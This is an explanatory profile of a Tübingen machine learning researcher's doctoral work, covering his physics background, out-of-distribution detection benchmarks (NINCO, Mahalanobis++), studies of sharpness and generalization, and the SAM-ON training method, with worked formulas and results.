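# Maximilian Müller: doctoral research in Matthias Hein's machine learning group at Tübingen

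## Education, doctorate and collaborators

Maximilian Müller is a machine learning researcher who studies how reliable neural networks are and how to make them more reliable. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, are long chains of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer sets by training on examples. Müller earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where Matthias Hein leads a machine learning group. He had his oral examination on 13 February 2026, and the university published his thesis on 23 February.

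Müller's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Detection, Sharpness, and Unlearning* (2026), covers three subjects. One is how an image classifier can recognize an input that belongs to none of the classes it knows. For this he helped build a hand-checked test set, NINCO, and devised a detection method, Mahalanobis++. Another is sharpness, which is how much a model's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) rises when its weights change slightly. Müller's experiments gave little support to researchers' long-held suspicion that low sharpness explains good generalization, meaning good performance on data outside the training set. The last subject is unlearning in language models, which means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour. Developers usually attempt this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data.

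Robustness, in a rather broad sense, connects Müller's research topics. For example, he treats sharpness as robustness to changes in a model's weights, and he tests unlearning partly by checking whether the removed knowledge returns after further training on unrelated data.

### From plasma physics to machine learning

Before his doctorate, Müller studied physics at LMU Munich. According to his CV, he received his bachelor's degree in 2018 and his master's in 2021, and wrote both theses at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics. Many fusion reactor designs need an electric current running through the hot plasma, and microwaves tuned to the frequency at which electrons circle the magnetic field can drive some of it. Müller's bachelor's thesis was about estimating this current quickly, which helps engineers compare designs. In 2018 he published a procedure for doing so in *Physics of Plasmas*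 with E. Poli, H. Zohm and M. Kovari. According to his list of papers, *Publications*, the procedure finds the best achievable current from a reactor's overall parameters with a single numerical calculation of the drive efficiency.

Between his two physics degrees, Müller took a master's in data science at the Barcelona GSE, a graduate school of economics, from 2019 to 2020. His thesis there was on fast inference for crossed random effects models, which are used for data with overlapping groupings, such as film ratings that depend on both the viewer and the film. He then worked remotely as a research assistant at Bocconi University in Milan until 2021, developing scalable algorithms for Bayesian statistics. His physics master's thesis combined physics and statistics to measure uncertainty in machine-learned fluid simulations.

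A paper on the same subject shows what this involved. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight and therefore gives one answer per input. Mueller, Greif and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Stochastic Predictions of Bayesian Neural Networks for Fluid Simulations*, used Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over the weights instead. Drawing weights from the distribution again and again produces a spread of answers to the same input. The average serves as the prediction and the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. Training maximizes

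E[log p(Y | w, X)] − (1/λ) · KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)),

where X and Y are the inputs and correct outputs, w the weights, q the distribution that the network learns and p a prior distribution fixed beforehand. The left-hand term rewards fit to the data. The right-hand term penalizes distance from the prior, and as λ grows that penalty fades and the network approaches an ordinary one.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the predicted distribution is wide where the prediction is poor, and whether it can reproduce flows that might go more than one way. Their easiest test used simulations of steady air flow around 1,505 aerofoil shapes. For this test they obtained the distribution from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and averaged twenty predictions per shape. The averages were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network's predictions at low dropout rates, and at the highest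 rate the error fell by about a quarter. A variant that switches off whole blocks of the network's internal signals barely improved accuracy, though its individual predictions looked smoother. With both methods, most of the uncertainty was close to the aerofoil, where the flow is more turbulent and harder to predict.

A rising plume with random disturbances at every time step was much harder. Uncertainty increased with error, so it worked as a warning. But the spread of answers never included the other possible outcomes, such as the plume bending left instead of right, and the ordinary network had lower error at every level of disturbance.

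The third test was again on plasma. Simulating turbulence on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 cells takes little compute, but small errors build up until only noise remains. Mueller and colleagues trained a Bayesian network to correct the simulation after each step, which preserved the large structures. Three runs from the same starting frame diverged, and after about 30 units of simulated time no correlation between them was measurable. Divergence is desirable in a chaotic system, but on its own it is weak evidence that the runs are physically right. Mueller and colleagues left for future work the averages that matter most for such a plasma, such as heat flux and particle transport.

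Müller also co-wrote the online textbook *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) with Thuerey, Holl and three others. The simulation group at the Technical University of Munich maintains the book, which combines text with programs that readers can run in a browser. The opening example shows why a single answer can be a bad one when several are correct. Every positive number has a positive and a negative square root, and a network trained on a random mixture of both settles near zero, which is neither root. A later part introduces Bayesian networks and applies them to the aerofoil problem. This is very close to Müller's master's thesis, but Thuerey and colleagues list the contributors alphabetically without assigning chapters, so we can only guess which parts he wrote.

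### Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

Müller began his doctorate in 2021 through ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research, with Hein as main supervisor and Gergely Neu as co-supervisor. His page on the ELLIS site, *Maximilian Müller*, lists the project title as "Trustworthy Machine Learning for safety-critical applications". ELLIS also lists a research exchange from September 2022 to March 2023 but does not name the host.

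He took up the problem of image classifiers assigning a class to images that belong to none of their classes. Image classifiers commonly train on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, the network computes a feature vector, the list of numbers it holds just before its final layer. The final layer turns this vector into one score per class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The highest probability is the network's confidence. Because there is no option for "none of these", the network assigns even a photograph of something outside the 1,000 classes to one of them, often with high confidence.

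An input is in-distribution if it belongs to one of the classes that the classifier learned, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies this strictly to photographs, counting an image as in-distribution if even one object from any of the classes is visible, including in the background. An OOD detector is a method for rejecting OOD inputs while letting the others through. After a rejection, the system might ask a person, move to a safe state or give no answer, depending on the application.

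Good generalization, as developers usually measure it, does not protect against failure here. Developers can measure excellent accuracy on new photographs from the same 1,000 classes and still learn nothing about how the network behaves on a photograph from another class.

Müller justifies the work largely by its value in medicine. The ELLIS summary lists three difficulties with medical data: classes often resemble one another, training data are noisy, and some classes have very few examples. It adds that networks are "typically unable to communicate low confidence" when an input differs from what they saw in training. A diagnostic system that cannot flag such an input will give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, so Müller calls the ability to flag it crucial in safety-critical areas. On his university profile, he names medical applications as a particular focus, and in a 2024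 workshop paper he and Hein treated extremely rare tissue types in microscope images as out-of-distribution inputs to detect.

Müller has tested OpenAI's models for safety problems as an outside contractor since 2023, but his CV, the two profiles and the publication list contain no statement on the wider risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it.

Hein's group had already found a mathematical reason for the overconfidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, become almost certain of their answers on inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The three researchers presented the result in 2019 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

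The proof is short enough to follow. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region the class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. Now take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. As there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there for good. In that last region the gap between the scores of the leading class k and any other class l is

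α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

where v_k is the row of V that belongs to class k. The gap grows in proportion to α. The softmax takes exponentials of the scores, so the share of every other class shrinks towards zero and the confidence in class k approaches 100%. The argument needs only that no two rows of V are identical, which holds for practically any trained network, and it covers almost every direction in which one might move.

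Adjusting the outputs afterwards therefore cannot solve the problem. A popular adjustment divides all scores by a constant, but a gap between scores that grows without limit still does after the division. Hein and colleagues also showed that the fault is specific to the architecture. Radial basis function networks, an older type whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

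Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no real image can lie infinitely far away, and the theorem does not apply to images directly. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three other data sets. They then cut the results back to the permitted range of pixel values, and about 99% or more of these noise images still received over 95% confidence.

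Their remedy was to add noise images to the training and penalize confidence on them, including at the worst point in the neighbourhood of each one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered average confidence on pictures of house numbers from 80% to 26% without reducing its accuracy on the original task. But the same network's average confidence on CIFAR-100, which has different classes but similar photographs, stayed at 76%. Unfamiliar inputs that look like the training data are harder to handle, and Müller's later work on detection deals largely with them. The theorem still held for networks trained this way, which reached 99.9% confidence once the noise was large enough.

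Hein and colleagues concluded that a full solution needs a different architecture, and several researchers in Tübingen looked for one. Their papers include *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, by Alexander Meinke and Hein, and *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, by Agustinus Kristiadi, Hein and Philipp Hennig, both from 2020. A Tübingen doctoral thesis, *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), combined earlier techniques into classifiers with a proven guarantee of this sort. The Bayesian approach would have suited someone with Müller's background, but in his own papers on detection he mostly starts from ordinary trained networks and studies how well they can be used to spot unfamiliar inputs.

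### Collaborators and present position

Hein co-authored all of Müller's papers on detection, sharpness and unlearning. Julian Bitterwolf, who had worked on the ReLU theorem, shared first authorship of the NINCO paper with Müller and left the group in 2024.

Maksym Andriushchenko, the second author of the ReLU paper, had been a master's student in the group and went on to a doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne. He was first author of the 2023 study of sharpness and generalization, written with Francesco Croce, Müller, Hein and Nicolas Flammarion. Flammarion is listed last, the usual position for a senior author in machine learning papers. Müller was first author of the other sharpness paper that year, on a training method called sharpness-aware minimization, written with Tiffany Vlaar, David Rolnick and Hein.

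Croce also worked on unlearning. He left Tübingen in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland, according to the group's University of Tübingen staff page, *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein*. Naman Deep Singh, first author of the unlearning paper, took his master's in the group and stayed for a doctorate. The entry *Maximilian Müller* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists these papers alongside work by namesakes in cryptography and fabric inspection.

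It is unclear where Müller has worked since his defence. His CV and university profile still describe him as a doctoral student. The group lists its former members, most with a later employer, but he was not on the list in August 2026. His absence may mean that he stayed in Tübingen, but it is weak evidence.

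## Detecting images that belong to no known class

Müller has written two main papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In the NINCO paper (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that most of the image sets researchers used to test their detectors had serious flaws, and they built a cleaner one. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein fixed a detection method that had worked very well on some networks but poorly on others.

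Both papers evaluate OOD detectors by their false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR. A detector gives each image a score, which should be high for images from the known classes and low for all others, and rejects images that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, known as the maximum softmax probability or MSP. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The FPR is the share of OOD images that it also accepts at that threshold. A lower FPR is better, and a detector that assigned scores at random would have an FPR of 95%.

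### Known objects in the test images

The FPR is only meaningful if the OOD test images contain none of the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a test image of a flying fox, a bat outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the background contains oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that processes an image as a series of patches, recognized the oranges and was confident enough to accept the image, which counted as a false positive. A weaker network, ResNet-50, classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct.

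To find out how common this was, the three researchers looked through 400 random images from each of eleven test sets, ignoring unclear cases.

| Test set | Share of images with an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
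| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the contamination came from the choice of classes. Places had a class for hayfields, although hay is an ImageNet class, and the largest group in Species was fungi, which mostly fall under ImageNet's "mushroom". Other images belonged to a class that didn't overlap with ImageNet but also showed an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

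These shares are large enough to make the measured FPR nearly useless. A detector that rejected every truly unfamiliar image in Places and accepted the images with known objects at the usual rate of 95% would still have a measured FPR of about 57%. With one strong detector, over 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained a known object.

Removing the contaminated images also widened the measured gap between two detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested one ViT with two scores, MSP and the better-performing Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the known classes. On Species, cleaning lowered the FPR by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

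### NINCO

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species and the rest from other image collections, food photographs and websites. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein selected the classes and inspected every image themselves, whereas earlier teams had often hired outside labellers. They displayed a ViT's five most likely classes next to each image to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed an image if any known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the unfamiliar object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

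They applied the class definitions strictly. One of the names ImageNet lists for its orangutan class, *Pongo pygmaeus*, covers only the Bornean species, but they did not count the Sumatran orangutan as OOD because it still fits the name "orangutan". They counted the northern elephant seal as OOD because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion.

Alongside NINCO, they released the 2,715 images left after they cleaned their samples from the eleven older sets. They also collected 17 synthetic "unit tests", including plain black images and various kinds of noise, which any good detector should reject. A detector fails a unit test if its FPR on that test is above 10%.

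Methods ranked differently on NINCO than on the older, contaminated sets. For one ViT, the best method on the older sets was ViM, which combines feature vectors with class scores, while the best on NINCO was the Mahalanobis distance. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, rose from sixth to second place. It subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. NINCO also contains different classes, so contamination may not explain the entire change. But Bitterwolf and colleagues reached similar overall conclusions on the cleaned parts of the older sets.

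Pretraining had a large effect. Many image classifiers train first on a bigger collection, such as ImageNet-21K (nearly 22,000 classes), and only then on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. The best combination in 2023 was the Mahalanobis distance applied to a ViT pretrained this way. Its FPR, averaged over the 64 classes, was 27.5%, against 51.9% for MSP on the same network. All nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K got below 53.7% with at least one method, which no network trained on ImageNet-1K alone managed.

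Higher accuracy explains only part of this. One of the nine, BiT, classified only 82.3% of ordinary test images correctly but reached an FPR of 40.7%. An EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million other images had 86.8% accuracy, but its lowest FPR was 55.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that some kinds of pretraining produce feature vectors much better suited to detection than others. ImageNet-21K includes many of NINCO's classes, which could have given the pretrained networks an advantage, but the researchers found no substantial sign that their advantage was larger on those classes. Results differed considerably between the overlapping and the other classes, but this was also true of several networks without pretraining.

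Even the best detector failed badly on some classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders. Both are hard for people too, but the detector also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which resemble ImageNet's bagels. The fur seals can be told apart from sea lions, since a ViT trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K classified them as fur seals 92% of the time.

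ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance also failed several of the unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. In practice, a broken or covered camera can produce such images.

Later papers have improved on the 2023 scores. Müller and Hein's 2025 paper reported a best FPR of 18.4% on NINCO. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues measured 16.9% with the network EVA02-L, and 12.2% on the cleaned images from the older sets. The comparison with the 2023 figure of 27.5% is rough, because that figure averages over classes and the 2026 figure counts all images together.

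NINCO is still in regular use. The OpenOOD benchmark collection includes it, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses it as a contamination-free test set. But detectors that do well on NINCO can still fail on harder images. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched for errors in the ImageNet-1K validation images, the usual source of in-distribution test images, and found 655 that show something outside the 1,000 classes. With its best detector, EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of them as belonging to a known class. These images had passed ImageNet's original human checks, so they closely resemble the known classes. NINCO's images come from other sources, and Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that a detector might exploit differences in the photographs that are unrelated to the objects in them.

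### Mahalanobis++

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis distance as an OOD score in 2018. From the training images one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c. One also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features scatter around their class means in each direction. All classes share the same Σ. A new image with feature vector z then has the distance

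min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where min_c means the smallest value over all classes. Because of Σ⁻¹, a deviation counts for more in directions in which the features of a class normally vary little. The detector rejects images whose distance is too large.

The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with the same spread for every class. Müller and Hein suspected that many networks violate this assumption. NINCO and their 2024 workshop paper, *How to train your ViT for OOD detection*, had shown that the method worked better on some networks than on others. SwinV2, for example, classifies more accurately than the ViT that did so well on NINCO (87.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR on NINCO with the Mahalanobis distance was 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

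They tested the assumption by looking at the lengths of the feature vectors. For Gaussian features, the squared length of a vector from class c is on average

tr(Σ) + ‖μ_c‖²,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. A SwinV2 vector has 1,024 components, and in a sum of so many squares the random ups and downs largely cancel. Vectors of one class should therefore all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2 they did not. Lengths varied far more than expected, both within classes and between them, and extreme values were much too common.

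The length of the feature vectors influenced the score, so images with short vectors got small distances and looked familiar, whatever they showed. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. Length also explains the failures on black images, which contain little variation, produce weak signals in the network and end up with short vectors.

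An example with two features shows how this can mislead a detector. Let Σ be the identity matrix, so that the formula gives the ordinary squared distance, and let the only class have its mean at (4, 0). A familiar image with feature vector (8, 0) scores (8 − 4)² = 16, because its vector points in the same direction as the mean but is twice as long. An unfamiliar image with feature vector (2, 2) points in a different direction, but its vector is short and it scores only (2 − 4)² + 2² = 8, so the detector ranks it as closer to the class than the familiar image.

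Müller and Hein fix this by normalizing the features. They divide every feature vector z by its length ‖z‖ before estimating the means and the covariance, and do the same to the feature vector of each new image. In the example, the familiar image moves to (1, 0) and the unfamiliar one to about (0.71, 0.71). With the class mean now at (1, 0) and Σ still the identity, the scores are 0 and about 0.59, so the unfamiliar image now correctly gets the higher score. The network needs no further training.

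Normalization discards any information in a feature vector's length. Some earlier researchers had used length to detect OOD images, because these tended to produce shorter vectors in their networks. Müller and Hein found that in ordinary pretrained networks OOD vectors can also be longer. After normalization, SwinV2's features were closer to a Gaussian, and the spread of individual classes deviated about half as much from the shared Σ as before.

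They tested the method on 44 publicly available networks and the five test sets of OpenOOD. Normalization lowered the average FPR from 42.5% to 34.9%. ViM, the best competitor that does not use the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.9%. Several of the five sets, including SSB-hard, are contaminated, so the results on NINCO alone are more informative. On NINCO, the average FPR fell from 53.8% to 42.9%, and SwinV2's fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Normalization also removed all the unit-test failures in the three networks the paper highlights, one of which had failed 14 of the 17 tests.

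Three networks did slightly worse with normalization on the five-set average. One was a ResNet-50, whose FPR rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. The others were two ViTs trained with a recipe called "augreg", including the network that scored 31.3%. Their vectors already had the regular lengths that the theory predicts, so normalization had little to correct. Some EVA02 networks improved by only one or two points.

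Later tests by other groups mostly support the method. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 21 detectors on their new set of 655 images, using eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR on six of the networks. But the lead was small, between two and three points in the cases they single out, and even the lowest FPR was 64.4%.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz asked in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (ICML 2026) whether full normalization is the right amount. They divide z by ‖z‖^β, so β = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and test sets and was sometimes negative, which makes long vectors even longer. They choose β from the training data alone, using the number of directions in which neighbouring feature vectors differ and how strongly each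 class concentrates along its main directions.

In their tests on twelve networks, the average FPR was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with full normalization (Mahalanobis++) and 35.3% with the tuned β. Tuning's small advantage over Mahalanobis++ comes mostly from two ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where full normalization had raised the FPR by about three points and tuning reversed the increase. Full normalization therefore seems a good default, with tuning mainly a safeguard for networks that do not need normalization. The Mahalanobis distance's continued dependence on the network may be the more important result, since the FPR with tuning still ranged from 25.3% to 45.5%.

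### An objection to the whole approach

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that improvements of this kind cannot solve the problem. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its classes from one another. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. MSP measures the network's uncertainty about which label to give, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the known classes. An in-distribution photograph of two known objects can produce high uncertainty, and an unfamiliar object can produce ordinary features.

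They demonstrated this with a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified about 95% of new images correctly. Its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random in-distribution image above a random OOD one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.537.

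For networks trained on ImageNet-1K, Li and colleagues separated two sources of error. They first trained an "oracle", a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, which a real detector could not do because it has no OOD examples. They treat the oracle's mistakes as errors that no method based on the features can avoid. They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD set, which raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. Nobody could have chosen these directions in advance, because directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

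In another experiment, they moved the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features step by step towards the identity. With each step, the Gaussian model fit the training data less well, yet detection improved. So a better Gaussian fit is not enough to explain why normalization helps in Mahalanobis++. Müller and Hein's experiment with artificially lengthened vectors suggests that removing length matters in itself, but normalization changes both length and fit, and their results do not show how much each contributes.

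A defender of detectors could reply that the argument shows only that no classifier can be relied on to detect everything, not that detection isn't worth attempting.

Li and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. A network that separates 1,000 classes, or 22,000, must learn far more distinctions than one that separates three, and the falling error on NINCO shows that detectors can use them. The "unavoidable" errors may not all be unavoidable, because the oracle was limited to flat boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar features, whereas the Mahalanobis distance produces curved ones.

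The remaining objection is still serious, as the 655 images from the ImageNet validation set show. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested them on eight vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names. With only the ImageNet names, the models had an average FPR of 77.8% at best. Adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects lowered it to 13.8%. The models could evidently tell most of the objects apart, but only when given the right alternatives. When the added names were instead close relatives of each ImageNet class, generated by a language model, the average was 58.6%.

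In some applications developers do know roughly what to expect, as with the rare tissue types in *LoGex*, Müller and Hein's 2024 workshop paper.

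## Testing whether flat minima explain generalization

In 2023 Müller also worked on an older question about generalization. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly in many ways, and some of these solutions do much better on new data than others. Since the 1990s researchers have suspected that the better ones are flat minima. Training moves the weights towards a minimum, where no small change to them lowers the loss. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low all around it and sharp if the loss rises steeply. The usual argument is that the loss on new data looks like the training loss shifted slightly sideways. After such a shift, weights at a flat minimum still have a low loss, while weights at a sharp one may have a much higher loss.

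With L for the training loss and w for the weights, sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a small distance ρ of the weights:

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + δ) − L(w).

Some researchers use the average rise over random changes δ instead of the largest.

A network with two weights shows the main difficulty with this definition. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is (ab − 1)² because it should learn to return the input unchanged. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have zero loss and compute the same function. But the curvature in b (the second derivative of the loss) is 2a², which is 2 when a = 1 and 200 when a = 10. Raising b by 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the loss when a = 1 and 1 when a = 10. In real networks too, one can often multiply the weights of one layer by a constant and divide those of the next layer by it without changing any output. Laurent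 Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling in 2017 to show that a minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing how well the network generalizes.

Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes this dependence by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight. Suppose each weight may change by up to 10% of its value. The worst case is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 starting from a = 1, b = 1, and 11 × 0.11 = 1.21 starting from a = 10, b = 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.0441 at both settings.

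Sharpness also depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. Once a classifier gets every training image right, multiplying its class scores by a large constant pushes both loss and sharpness towards zero without changing any of its predictions. Logit normalization prevents this by dividing the scores for each input by their standard deviation.

### Sharpness and test error in hundreds of models

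Most of the evidence for the hypothesis came from small image sets and older convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce, Müller and two coauthors tested adaptive sharpness mainly on transformers. They looked for evidence of either a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with generalization, or a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp models do too.

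They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. τ is 1 if the sharper model always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower one, and near 0 if there is no relation. They compared only models with the same architecture and training data.

Their first set was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K with different settings, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. With logit normalization, sharpness separated the models trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, but this division did not match the differences in error. Without logit normalization, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

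They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On shifted data, such as sketches of the same classes, the sharper models consistently did better. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain this. Versions fine-tuned with higher learning rates tended to be flatter. But large steps also damage the features that CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features work better on unusual images.

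The language models in the study were 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random seed. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on one set of harder sentences their error ranged from about 45% to 95%. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Andriushchenko and colleagues considered whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training could explain these results. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varied the learning rate, image augmentation and other settings, and kept only models with at most 1% training error. They compared twelve definitions of sharpness, including average and worst-case, standard and adaptive. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter models had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, however, τ was only 0.30 with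 one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 with another. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68, and models whose sharpness differed tenfold often had the same test error.

Sharpness correlated much more reliably with the learning rate than with generalization, and higher rates gave flatter models. This could explain why earlier studies linked flatness to better generalization. A high learning rate often improves accuracy when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together, but it can reduce accuracy in fine-tuning.

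A simple model suggests that no single definition of sharpness could work everywhere. It extends the two-weight example to many inputs, each with its own coefficient β_i = u_i v_i. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of all |β_i|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |β_i|. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is a better one when all of them matter about equally. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing the data, and even with the right one, τ was only about 0.8 across 200 trained instances of the model.

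The models in the ImageNet and CLIP pools differed in several training settings at once, so the correlations cannot show the effect of lowering sharpness alone. They are still evidence against the common claim that flatter minima generalize better, because people usually apply that claim to mixed collections of models like these.

### SAM on the normalization layers alone

A method that deliberately seeks flat minima comes closer to an experiment. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), and it improved accuracy in many settings. Its objective is

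min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε),

so it looks for weights whose worst neighbour within distance ρ still has a low loss. Finding the worst neighbour exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it in a two-step update:

1. ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖
2. w ← w − α ∇L(w + ε)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which points in the direction of the steepest rise in loss, and α is the learning rate. Step 1 finds a point a distance ρ uphill. Step 2 computes the gradient at that point but applies it to the original weights. This takes an extra gradient computation per update.

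Müller, Vlaar and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, restricted step 1 to the normalization layers. Such a layer transforms a signal x into

γ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Their variant, SAM-ON, perturbs only the γ and β parameters, which typically make up 0.1% of all parameters or less. Step 2 still updates the whole network. (In *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023) use "normalization" for the division by ‖∇L(w)‖ in step 1, which has nothing to do with these layers.)

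Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Full SAM | SAM-ON |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ViT-S/32, ImageNet | 68.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.0 | 78.1 | 77.9 |

The ResNet-50 figures for SAM come from a version that adapts the perturbation to the size of each layer's weights. With two other versions, SAM-ON was slightly ahead of full SAM on the same network. Its lead was generally clearer on CIFAR than on ImageNet, and it also depended on the training recipe. With stronger image augmentation, SAM-ON's lead on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet shrank from about one point to 0.1, which is within the variation between runs.

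Other researchers had already found that SAM can work well when it perturbs only some of the weights, so SAM-ON's advantage might have come from perturbing fewer of them. Müller and colleagues tested this on the WideResNet, where γ and β are only 0.05% of the parameters. Perturbing a random 0.05% gave 81.0% accuracy, barely more than ordinary training. An existing method that selects weights by their estimated influence on the network's output reached 83.1% with the same share, equal to full SAM but a point below SAM-ON, so the choice of weights evidently matters a great deal.

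They then measured the sharpness of the trained WideResNets, using the definition that had correlated best with test error on CIFAR in the other 2023 study. At ρ = 0.003, sharpness was 0.071 after ordinary training, 0.048 after full SAM and 0.090 after SAM-ON. The SAM-ON networks had the highest accuracy but were also the sharpest, and the order was the same at larger values of ρ.

### What follows from a sharper but better network

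The SAM-ON results rule out the simplest explanation of SAM, that it helps only by making the network as a whole flatter. By this measure of sharpness, a network can gain the benefit without being less sharp than one trained ordinarily.

Flatness may still contribute to full SAM's accuracy, since full SAM did reduce sharpness and two methods can improve accuracy for different reasons. SAM-ON trains the network to withstand changes to γ and β, so the network may be flat in those directions and sharp in the others. SAM-ON was sharper than full SAM by most of the definitions of sharpness that Müller and colleagues tried, but not by all of them. The main sharpness comparison covers only one architecture on one dataset.

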